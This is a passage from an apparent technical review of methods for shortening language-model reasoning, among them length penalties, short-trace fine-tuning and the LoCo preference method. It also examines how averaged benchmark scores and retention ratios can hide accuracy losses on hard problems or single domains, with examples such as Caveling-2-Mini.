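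DeepSeek's reinforcement formula can also amplify a mild penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only the three correct responses from the example, their rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 become +1.22, 0 and −1.22. An *α* of 0.05 would bring the rewards much closer together, but the division would still produce the same values. Lowering *α* therefore does not soften the penalty on problems that the model always solves. Arora and Zanette saw accuracy fall sharply with this division, so they left it out.

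There is a similar risk when every response in a group is wrong. If the reward penalises the length of wrong answers, the rewards in such a group differ only because of length. Two wrong responses of 500 and 510 tokens would get +1 and −1, however small the penalty. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute many collapses to this. All three of their Qwen3-1.7B runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed. With the weakest such term, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%.

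The mathematics is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Two runs without the term used the same settings and different random starts; one ended at 84.4%, while the other also collapsed, ending at 59.6%. The reward formula given for the three runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the reverse of the penalty in the explanation. Lee and colleagues propose a reward that gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and reduces that bonus when accuracy drops. This reward shortened output on MATH-500 by 62%, with accuracy close to the original.

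Training also needs enough correct answers to reinforce. Wu and colleagues divided their problems into easy ones, which the model solved more than half the time, and hard ones. Training on only the hard problems led to collapse, because the model was rarely rewarded for a correct answer and was mostly pushed to be brief. Training on only the easy problems was the most stable, and accuracy on AIME was about as good as with the full set.

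Even under the mastery rule, a model trained for too long eventually gave wrong answers with no reasoning. Li, Duo and colleagues suggest that this happened because a problem the model always failed no longer counted as mastered, so it carried no length penalty. Their remedy is to stop training at the first sustained fall in accuracy, but this would miss a fall in any domain not covered by the tests used to track accuracy during training.

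### Fine-tuning on shorter examples

One way to shorten a model's reasoning is supervised fine-tuning on short example responses, which trains the model to reproduce them. Arora and Zanette sampled eight responses to each problem and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. This worked less well than cutting off the original model's output at a token limit.

In *Long-Short Chain-of-Thought Mixture Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was not yet a reasoning model, on both long and short reasoning traces. The long ones were 1,000 traces written by R1. A second model shortened them, with instructions to keep the original steps and checks and remove redundant words. In training, Yu and colleagues paired the long traces with prompts for "detailed" thinking and the short ones with prompts for "brief" thinking. In the tests, they prompted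 the model for something in between.

| Traces used in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Output compared with long only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | 92.4% | 53.3% | |
| Short only | 82.6% | 16.7% | 74% and 88% shorter |
| Both | 94.6% | 60.0% | 30% and 25% shorter |

The mixture's lead over long traces is two of the 30 AIME problems, no more than the variation between runs. The loss from short traces alone is 11 problems, too many to attribute to chance. The mixture scored only 33.3% on AIME when the second model could compress the traces freely, without keeping the steps. The reported 48% average reduction in output came largely from graduate-level science questions, where output shrank by 61%.

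The baseline in this experiment is a model trained on long traces, not a finished reasoning model that then had to write less. The result therefore shows how to avoid teaching excess length, but it is weaker evidence about how to remove it later.

### Preference training: the LoCo method

Preference training uses pairs of texts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Pairs of complete responses have a drawback here. A short and a long solution may take quite different routes, so the pair does not show where the longer one should have stopped. LoCo, the method of Yuan and colleagues, compares two ways of continuing from the same point:

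1. R1-Distill 7B writes three responses to each mathematics problem. The program keeps the shortest correct one and splits its trace into steps at the paragraph breaks.
2. For each step, the program computes a confidence *c*, the average probability of the model's most likely next token. It also computes a volatility, (*cᵢ* − *cᵢ₋₁*)²/4. If confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.75, the volatility is 0.01.
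3. The program flags steps that are in the lowest quarter for confidence and the highest quarter for volatility.
4. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, reads the trace up to each flagged step and judges the step that follows. The program keeps the point only if that next step repeats settled matters, and drops it if the step makes progress or states the final answer.
5. The program freezes the trace at that point, and R1-Distill 7B writes eight new continuations. The program keeps the shortest one that reaches the correct answer. If none does, it discards the point.
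6. The new continuation becomes the preferred text and the original continuation the rejected one, provided the new one saves at least 300 tokens. Each problem supplies at most three pairs.

In the pens example, the frozen part might end with "4 × $2 = $8". The preferred continuation would state the answer, and the rejected one would contain the two rechecks. A real pair would need a much longer trace to save 300 tokens.

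The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here *x* is the problem with the frozen trace, *y⁺* is the preferred continuation and *y⁻* is the rejected one. *π_θ* is the probability under the model being trained, and *π*_ref is the probability under an unchanged copy. 𝔼 is the average over all pairs, and *β*, set to 0.1, controls how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the short continuation and halves that of the long one, the loss for that pair falls to 0.63.

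| | Accuracy, full | Accuracy, LoCo | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.3% | 91.6% | 42% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.8% | 54.2% | 45% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.4% | 45% |

The AIME gains may be due to chance, since accuracy varied by roughly 4 to 7 points between samples. The reductions in length are far larger than the variation in length. They were also about as large on AIME as on easier problems, which is unusual.

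Yuan and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. When they paired the longest and shortest correct complete responses, accuracy on the 2024 AIME was the same, but token use fell by only 11%. Arora and Zanette also got poor results from DPO with such pairs. Freezing the trace at random points cut token use by 42% but lowered accuracy to 48.3%. Using continuations written by GPT-5.4, a stronger model, cut token use by 32%, perhaps because they were less like what R1-Distill 7B would write itself.

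These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model from early 2025. The pairs require known correct answers, which are harder to obtain for open-ended questions. The trained model also wrote shorter responses on programming tests, although it was trained to do so only on mathematics.

### Hard problems lose the most

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on the same problems using several methods. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B, along with token counts averaged over seven mathematics tests. HMMT is a difficult contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

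| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.7% | 93.0% | 64.4% | 50.0% | 29.5% | 9,250 |
| No length term | 96.1% | 93.6% | 66.4% | 52.7% | 31.7% | 5,998 |
| Kimi-style penalty | 94.8% | 91.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 24.4% | 3,967 |
| ShorterBetter | 95.2% | 91.8% | 53.6% | 44.0% | 24.8% | 4,075 |
| ICR | 96.1% | 95.0% | 67.5% | 53.8% | 34.1% | 5,133 |

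With the Kimi-style penalty, the retention ratio was 0.99 on grade-school problems but 0.81 to 0.85 on the three contests. ShorterBetter shows the same pattern, and the AIME gain reported in its original paper did not recur. *SmartThinker* (2026) also found ShorterBetter's target lengths much more aggressive than those of its own method.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for L1. L1-Exact used 61% fewer tokens on average than the original 7B model. Its score was slightly lower on MATH-500 (91.9% against 93.0%), but the gap was larger on the 2025 AIME (28.7% against 37.5%).

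One reason may be that extra reasoning makes little difference on problems a model almost always or almost never solves. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length affects accuracy mainly on questions the model solves some of the time. For many small models, these include contest problems but not grade-school problems.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness during training. It was negative at first, so shorter responses to a problem were more often right and the model could safely write less. As compression continued, the correlation moved towards zero and this advantage disappeared. Stronger penalties shortened responses sooner but lost more accuracy for the same reduction in length. Their own method, ICR, gives extra reinforcement to the shortest correct response in each group instead of penalising length, so it doesn't reward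 brevity when every response in the group is wrong.

In the row without a length term, ordinary reinforcement learning made Qwen3-8B more accurate and shortened its output by 35%. Compared with that version, ICR shortened the output by another 14% and raised average accuracy by about 1 point, while the Kimi-style penalty shortened it by 34% and lowered accuracy by 6 points. Comparing a compressed model only with the model before training therefore mixes the effect of the compression with that of the additional training. Li, Li and colleagues put most of the penalty on steps that do little to raise the probability of the correct answer. Their method halved the output of R1-Distill 7B and raised average accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%, but they did not compare it with a version trained without a length term, so some of the change may come from the additional training.

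A model's average accuracy can also rise while the number of problems it solves at least once falls. Wu and colleagues trained seven Qwen3 models with their best recipe and gave each eight attempts at every problem on the 2025 AIME. Output was 14% to 47% shorter, and average accuracy held steady or rose for every model. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.1%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 86.7% to 83.3%. For one 30-billion-parameter model, that share fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. These drops are only one and two problems out of 30. Of the other five models, one gained one problem, one lost one, two stayed level, and the smallest gained three.

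## How can an average score hide a loss in one domain?

Suppose a tester scores a model in nine domains before and after shortening its reasoning. Eight scores rise by 1 point and the ninth falls by 8. The mean change is (8 × 1 − 8)/9 = 0, so average accuracy stays the same for someone whose tasks are spread evenly over the nine domains. But it falls by 3.5 points for someone with half their tasks in the ninth domain and the rest spread over the other eight.

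### Gains that cancel losses

The same thing can happen inside one test. If a compressed model solves ten tasks it used to fail and fails ten it used to solve, its score stays the same, whether the new failures are scattered at random or are all geometry problems.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such swaps between three successive OpenAI models. They asked each model 900 questions, 50 times each, always at medium effort. They counted a question as reliably changed if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. The table compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

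| | Change in mean score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +3.8 points | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +3.2 points | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | −2.0 points | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The three changes average +1.7 points, which hides the fall on IFBench. That fall appears under the benchmark's strict grader, but Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 under the looser one, which tolerates small differences in format.

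These models differ in much more than reasoning length, so the results are not evidence about compression. But all nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses, so an unchanged score after any change to a model may well combine the two.

### Averages of retention ratios

Retention ratios can mislead when a tester averages them. Take two tests with very different starting scores:

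| | Before | After | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 20% | 24% | 1.20 |
| Test B | 80% | 66% | 0.825 |
| Mean | 50% | 45% | 1.01 |

The mean ratio suggests that the model kept 101% of its ability, although its mean accuracy fell by 5 points. Dividing the mean scores gives 45/50 = 0.90 instead. With *b* for the score before compression and *c* for the score after, the two calculations on *n* tests are

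$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{c_i}{b_i} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

Averaging the ratios of new scores to old scores gives the most influence to tests on which the model was originally weak. A gain of 4 points on test A offsets a loss of 16 points on test B if the original score on A was a quarter of that on B. The ratios for weak tests are also the least stable. On a 30-problem exam, solving 7 problems instead of 6 gives a ratio of 1.17.

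The ratio for a single test can also mislead. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25%, so a model that starts at 60% and loses all its ability still has a ratio of about 0.42. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a better estimate of how much ability is left. For Qwen3-14B with Chain-of-Draft on GPQA Diamond, the plain ratio is 0.78 and the adjusted one is 0.64. When scores are near 100%, a ratio can make a large change in reliability look small. A fall from 98% to 96% gives a ratio of 0.98, although the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%.

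Average savings can also mislead. If compression cuts one test's output from 1,000 tokens per question to 200, and another's from 20,000 to 18,000, the mean cut is 45%, but the total for one question from each test falls by only 13%. *Ornith-1.0-9B-ThinkingCap*, by the developer khudgins, reports that a fine-tuned small coding model used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on mathematics prompts, with smaller reductions on code.

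### The choice and weighting of tests

An average gives every domain a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. Suppose a study uses six mathematics tests, one science test and one Python programming test. After compression, each mathematics score rises by 2 points, the science score stays the same and the Python score falls by 12. The mean over the eight tests is unchanged. If the tester first averages the six mathematics tests into one score, the mean over the three domains falls by 3.3 points. Rust has no weight in either calculation, so the model could lose all its ability in Rust without changing either average.

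Pooling the questions from several tests gives the largest test the most weight. Suppose a model answers 10 more of 1,000 science questions correctly, but its correct answers on 30 contest problems fall from 24 to 14. The pooled score does not change, although contest accuracy has fallen from 80% to 47%.

A headline can also leave out the test that shows the loss. BestHub's *Claude‑Opus‑4.6 Distilled Qwen3.5 v2* describes a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B, and its title advertises faster reasoning with the same code accuracy. The model's chain of thought is 24% shorter, but the article later reports that accuracy fell by 7.2% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Anyone who tested only code would have missed this drop. The model's developer attributes it to the choice of training data. The training used reasoning from a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, so shorter reasoning may not be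 the cause.

### Easy tests and forgiving scores

A small loss of ability is hard to detect with questions that a model answers easily. Suppose a test has 90 easy problems and 10 hard ones. The model solves all the easy problems both before and after compression, but it solves 5 of the hard ones before and only 3 after. The model's score falls from 95% to 93%, a retention ratio of 0.98, while the ratio on the hard problems alone is 0.60.

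Several standard tests now have this weakness when the model is strong. Before their main experiment, Xu and Wu tried 30 questions from each of 11 tests on the three OpenAI models to find questions that at least one model answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. On GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, a test of following instructions, only 7% to 27% of the questions qualified. Each model got each remaining question almost always right or almost always wrong. Such questions would reveal a large loss of ability, but probably not a slight one.

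Scores that give credit for repaired work can hide failures in a similar way. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) analysed 90 runs in which coding agents built the same web application, a shared board where teams post and discuss cards. A human evaluator scored each run on 14 criteria, giving 3 points if a feature worked the first time, 2 if it worked after one corrective prompt and 1 if the fault remained. The maximum was 42, and a fault that the agent repaired after one prompt lowered the total by only one point.

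The most common fault was in deployment with Docker, software that packages a program with everything it needs to run. The table compares two generations of Claude. The means cover all runs of each model, and the other rows cover runs at high effort.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total, out of 42 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| Docker deployment worked first time | 5 of 26 | 18 of 24 |
| Local development setup worked first time | 25 of 26 | 14 of 24 |

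Opus 4.7 was much better at Docker deployment but much worse at producing a program that started on the evaluator's own machine. The Docker improvement added about 0.56 points to the average total, and the setup problems subtracted about 0.38. The net change was less than 0.2 points on a total of about 41, even though the failure rate for local setup rose from 4% to 42%.

Mehta also compared effort levels on Opus 4.7. At xhigh effort, the mean total was 41.8, and 16 of 18 runs were perfect without correction. At high effort, one level lower, the mean total was 41.0, but only 5 of 18 runs were perfect. Lowering the effort therefore preserved 98% of the mean total but 31% of the perfect first attempts.

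In the basic condition, the median run produced about the same number of output tokens at both levels, so this study is not a clean test of shorter reasoning. It also covers only one application, one person marked the features, and Mehta did not assign the conditions at random. The sizes of the effects are therefore uncertain. But the scoring problem is arithmetic, and it would arise in any test that gives work most of the credit even if someone had to send it back.

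### The Caveling-2-Mini claim

Caveling-2-Mini, released in November 2026, shows how hard it can be to judge a claim based on averages. It is a compressed version of Inkling 2 Mini, an open 26-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines. Inkling 2 Mini writes a lot for its level of ability. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that it averages about 152,000 output tokens per task on Artificial Analysis' own general index, compared with 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B, which has the same score.

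Caveling's developer trained the model further to remove repeated checks and dead ends. Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) reports these results:

| | Accuracy kept | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nine tests, xhigh effort | 100.5% | 43.1% of reasoning |
| The same nine tests, low effort | 95.6% | 26.4% of reasoning |
| Two vision tests | 99.3% | 54.0% of all output |

All of these figures are the developer's own, but Caveman ran both models with the same prompts, random seeds and serving software, so the original is a matched baseline. Training included no vision tasks, so the vision tests are out-of-domain, though they contain only 250 questions.

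The nine other tests contain 3,935 questions and include AIME and MRCR, a test of finding details in very long texts. Caveman's summary table reports vision separately but combines these nine tests into one figure at each effort level, so it gives no separate result for mathematics, coding or any one programming language. If 100.5% is the mean of nine retention ratios, it could come from nine tests all close to 100%, or from eight at 102% and one at 88.5%.

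The result at low effort is more informative, because an average retention ratio of 0.956 means that at least one of the nine tests is at 0.956 or less. The loss could be spread evenly, or eight tests could be at 100% and the ninth at about 60%. Caveling also saved less at this level, perhaps because the original model already writes fewer unnecessary checks at low effort. The 100.5% figure does not apply to someone who uses the low setting to save money.

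Caveman also reports coding demonstrations. On a short Python exercise, reasoning fell from 778 tokens to 48, and both models' programs passed all the tests. In a longer trial, the models built a browser game and then converted it to 3D. Including all repairs, Caveling used 167,655 tokens and the original model used 336,715. Caveman describes this trial as an illustration because it covers one pair of tasks on one random seed. Both models produced working games, but the trial does not show how often each would succeed on the first attempt.

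The original model has much more detailed results. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives separate scores, such as 48.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. *Hill-climbing Inkling 2 Mini inference on one RTX PRO 6000* (Rogge, 2026) mentions comparisons with rival models on 48 benchmarks, of which Inkling 2 Mini led on 32. Running Caveling and the original on those tests under the same conditions would give a retention ratio for each test.

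### The case for averages

Averages are useful because they are less noisy than the scores that go into them. Suppose nine domains have 100 tasks each, and a model has an 80% chance of solving each task both before and after compression. Although its ability hasn't changed, chance would typically move each domain's score by about 6 points between two runs, and the mean of all nine by about 2. The largest drop among the nine domains would average about 8 points, as much as the loss in the example at the start of this section.

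Finer divisions make this worse. If a tester splits each domain into ten topics of ten tasks, one extra failure lowers a topic's score by 10 points, and with so many topics, at least one will almost certainly appear to have suffered. Xu and Wu accept that averages remain useful summaries of overall capability. They also cite an earlier study of small open models in which comparing single answers wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions as changed and missed 42% of those that had reliably changed.

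The losses they found are not chance results of this kind. When they randomly shuffled the answers between the two models in each comparison, essentially no changes met their criteria for reliability. But that confidence required 50 answers to each question from each model, or 135,000 in all.

An average is therefore better than separate scores at detecting a general decline, but poor at ruling out a decline in one domain. A low score in one domain is a reason to test that domain again, with more tasks or more attempts. Separate scores would not fully settle the Caveling claim either, because Caveman ran every test except AIME only once. Its nine tests have about 440 questions each on average, and at 80% accuracy, chance could easily move a score on a test of that size by 2 or 3 points. Separate scores could reveal a large drop in one domain, but could not reliably detect a loss of a point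 or two.

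## Why might shorter reasoning cost more on some tasks than on others?

Some reasoning text carries out computation that the model cannot do without writing, and some repeats or checks results that the model already has. In the pens example, "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs" and "4 × $2 = $8" are necessary computation, while the two rechecks go over results already reached. Removing necessary computation lowers accuracy. Removing repetition does little harm, and removing a check does harm only when the check would have caught an error. Tasks need computation, repetition and checks in different proportions, so the same percentage cut may be harmless in one domain and damaging in another.

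### Computation that needs written steps

Reasoning models are transformers, networks that send their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. One pass can do many computations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Each token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so a longer reasoning trace allows a longer sequence of dependent steps.

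He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed number of passes can reach. They prove that a transformer cannot exceed this ceiling if someone replaces its trace with text unrelated to the trace's content, such as filler. This holds whatever training the model has had:

$$\text{accuracy lost} \;\ge\; \text{accuracy with the trace} - \text{ceiling}$$

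In one experiment, small transformers had to combine a list of rotations into a single rotation, with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote down the running result after every rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When filler replaced the running results, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as random guessing. Models that left out only some of the running results also did no better than guessing.

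The limit matters only when a problem is too large for the model. Without written reasoning, a four-layer network could track about 30 rotations, and an eight-layer network about 110. A larger model may therefore be able to skip steps that a smaller one has to write out.

The ceiling on ordinary mathematics tests is unknown, but the losses were large. Replacing the trace with filler lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, and lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. When He and colleagues kept only the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's AIME traces, its accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%, respectively. Those figures closely follow the share of problems whose answer the model had already written by that point (16%, 38% and 68%).

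*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared domains more directly by having three models answer the same questions with and without written steps. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models wrote the steps. MATH is the collection from which MATH-500 comes, ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HumanEval consists of tasks that require writing short Python functions.

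| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| MATH | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| MMLU | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| HumanEval | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

These are older models without a trained reasoning phase, so the effect sizes will not carry over to current models, but the contrast between mathematics and recall is very large. Kurtulush warns that some of the science questions may have been in the training data, which would make written steps look less useful than they are. The programming results are harder to interpret because a program is itself text that the model can build on as it writes, so even the "direct" answers included some working.

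A domain can also mix both kinds of question. Kurtulush cites a finding by Sprague and colleagues that 95% of the benefit of written reasoning on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the response. The overall MMLU score could therefore hide a loss on those questions.

### How much of a trace is redundant?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured redundancy by cutting traces short. They split each correct trace into *N* steps, stopped the model after step 1, step 2 and so on, and forced an answer each time. If *k\** is the first step after which the forced answer is right, the redundancy of the trace is

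$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}$$

A 20-step trace is 75% redundant if it already yields the right answer after step 5. The measurement covered 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, with three traces per problem from each of four models. In a repeat of the measurement, an outside judge, GPT-4o mini, read the shortened trace and gave its own answer.

| | GSM8K, same model | GSM8K, outside judge | MATH-500, same model | MATH-500, outside judge |
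|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

Both tests cover only mathematics, so the study gives no figure for science, code or general questions. Even within mathematics, the redundant share of the reasoning varied. For R1-Distill 7B, it was 78% in prealgebra and 45% in intermediate algebra, and it fell from 73% on the easiest level of MATH-500 to 46% on the hardest. Redundancy was also lower on the hardest level for the other three models, though it was still 85% for QwQ-32B. The subjects did not rank in the same order for every model, so redundancy depends on the model as well as the subject.

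Two of R1's traces show the extremes. In one, the problem was to find where log *x*² is defined. The first step was enough to answer it, but R1 wrote 85 more, in which it repeatedly derived the same result and considered which base the logarithm had. In the other, the problem was to write a number in a different base. All 45 steps were necessary because each contributed a new substitution.

The high figures should be read with some caution. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the model's own answers and the outside judge's differ by almost 60 points. The largest model tested by He and colleagues also solved a third of MATH-500 without a trace, and any trace for such a problem counts as almost entirely redundant, whatever it contains. The redundant part is also hard to remove in practice. Zhai and colleagues tried stopping R1 once two steps in a row ended on the same number, a rule that works without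 knowing the right answer. This removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%. R1 often restates an intermediate number just before the last calculation, so the rule can stop it before it reaches the answer.

Evidence from other domains is weaker. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) removed or merged low-value steps in finished traces from Llama-3.1-8B. This cut token counts by 31% to 53% on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and StrategyQA (a set of commonsense questions), with little loss of accuracy. But Kurtulush found that the same model scored 82% on ARC-Challenge with no written steps and 86% with them, so the result on that benchmark is weak evidence that shorter reasoning preserves ability. Editing a finished trace is also easier than writing a short one, because the model has already done the computation and written down the results.

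### Do the extra tokens help, or what they contain?

Long and short traces usually differ in approach as well as length. In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) separated the two by sampling each of 25 models many times on the same question and pairing a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden.

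For 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer traces were 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500, which is practically no difference. But for DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, they were 1.9 points more accurate, or 3.2 points according to a second judge. This matters for compression research because many studies use R1-Distill models, whose extra text seems to help accuracy slightly more than other models' extra text does.

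Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text without knowing which trace was right. Checking, such as substituting the answer back into the equation, was more common when the longer trace was right than when the shorter one was, but restatement and elaboration were not. In a separate experiment, filler as long as a detailed explanation provided hardly any of the explanation's benefit.

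The natural traces covered only mathematics. For other tasks, Wang and Reid gave four models concise and wordy rewrites of the same reasoning. The wordy version helped all four at joining letters from several words, by up to 27.6 points. It lowered one model's accuracy by 20.6 points on a task about coin flips, and results on StrategyQA were mixed. Length can also help when a model gives up a failing plan and tries another. Pairing traces by plan leaves this out, because the longer trace no longer matches the shorter one.

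A little arithmetic shows why the value of checking depends on the task. Let *e* be the share of first answers that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and *f* the chance that it spoils a right one. The check then changes accuracy by

$$e\,d - (1-e)\,f$$

With *d* at 50% and *f* at 1%, a check raises accuracy by 0.02 percentage points if 2% of first answers are wrong, and by 14 points if 30% are. A model that learned to drop checks on easy problems would therefore lose almost no accuracy on those problems, but would lose a lot on harder ones if it also dropped them there.

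### Larger and harder problems

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy and length change with problem size. They gave five R1-Distill models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, four simple tasks: adding a list of numbers, checking that brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and finding the item at a given position. The size *n* ran from 2 to 500. Two formulas fitted the results:

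$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}, \qquad \ell(n) = A\left(\frac{n}{\tilde n}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The first formula gives the chance of a right answer, which starts near *p*₀ and decays towards a floor *p*_∞ at a rate set by the constant *ν*. For addition, *ν* was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. The second formula gives the average length of correct responses, where *ñ* is a reference size and *A* is the length at that size. In the position task, *α* was between 0.52 and 0.57, so doubling the list made correct responses 43% to 48% longer. Larger models solved larger problems, but there was no strong evidence that they used fewer tokens to do it.

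A token limit that leaves room to spare on small problems will therefore cut into the reasoning on larger problems of the same kind. However, the study shows the length the models used, which may be more than they needed. Part of that length is habit. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that changing only the first token of an existing trace, with the following text kept fixed, made the rest of the trace substantially longer or shorter.

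Puzzles give a similar picture with an important complication. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, compared models with and without reasoning on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. They found three ranges of difficulty:

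- On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well or better, with fewer tokens.
- On medium puzzles, reasoning gave a clear advantage.
- On large puzzles, both kinds of model failed completely. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had tokens left.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the test itself caused many of the failures. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs, so at about 10 tokens a move, 15 discs would take some 330,000 tokens, far above the 64,000 allowed. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models succeeded with 15 discs in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) addresses this objection by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages,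 so that no single reply has to hold every move.

The output limit does not explain all the failures, since most models failed before 9 discs and Lawsen's own estimate is that the limit would allow 12 or 13. Lawsen suggests that the models stopped before reaching the limit, rather than being cut off. But the objection does show that a problem with a long answer is not necessarily hard. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a puzzle with a much shorter solution may require searching among many possible moves.

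The exact thresholds are specific to models from early 2025, but the pattern matches the finding in *To Think or Not to Think* that reasoning length matters mainly on questions a model solves some of the time.

### Are shorter traces more accurate?

Advocates of compression sometimes also claim that shorter reasoning is better reasoning. Much of the support comes from *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025). They sampled 20 responses to each question from four models, then scored only the response with the shortest trace, the one with the longest, or one chosen at random. The mathematics column averages results from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the HMMT contest.

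| | Mathematics: shortest / random / longest | GPQA Diamond: shortest / random / longest |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 49B | 63.4% / 47.7% / 28.9% | 69.1% / 65.1% / 57.6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 60.0% / 55.5% / 37.8% | 64.7% / 62.5% / 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% / 68.9% / 56.7% | 64.7% / 63.7% / 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% / 78.2% / 58.9% | 75.8% / 76.2% / 63.1% |

The widely quoted figure of 34.5% is the gap between 63.4% and 28.9% in the first row. It is the largest of the four gaps in mathematics and compares the shortest and longest of 20 sampled responses. The shortest response scored 2 to 16 points higher than a random one in mathematics, and from 0.4 points lower to 4 points higher in science.

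All of this describes responses whose length the model set itself. It finishes early when it finds a good approach at once and keeps writing when it goes wrong. Suppose that in 14 of 20 attempts at a problem the model finds an approach quickly, writes 4,000 tokens and is right 12 times. In the other 6 it gets stuck, writes 12,000 tokens and is right twice. The short traces are right 86% of the time and the long ones 33%. But the stuck attempts would still be stuck at 4,000 tokens, so a limit there would remove their two right answers, unless the model guessed them, and lower accuracy from 70% to 60%.

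Comparing traces that follow the same plan supports this reading. In Wang and Reid's ordinary samples from a small Qwen3 model, longer traces tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.25), but the correlation was about zero when both traces followed the same plan. Hassid and colleagues also found that shorter attempts at the same question were better, although models used up to 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest third of questions as on the easiest third.

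Hassid and colleagues use this pattern to choose among responses. Their method runs several attempts in parallel, stops them all when the first few finish, and takes a vote among those. It beat an ordinary majority vote with less computation, but it still uses more computation than a single attempt.

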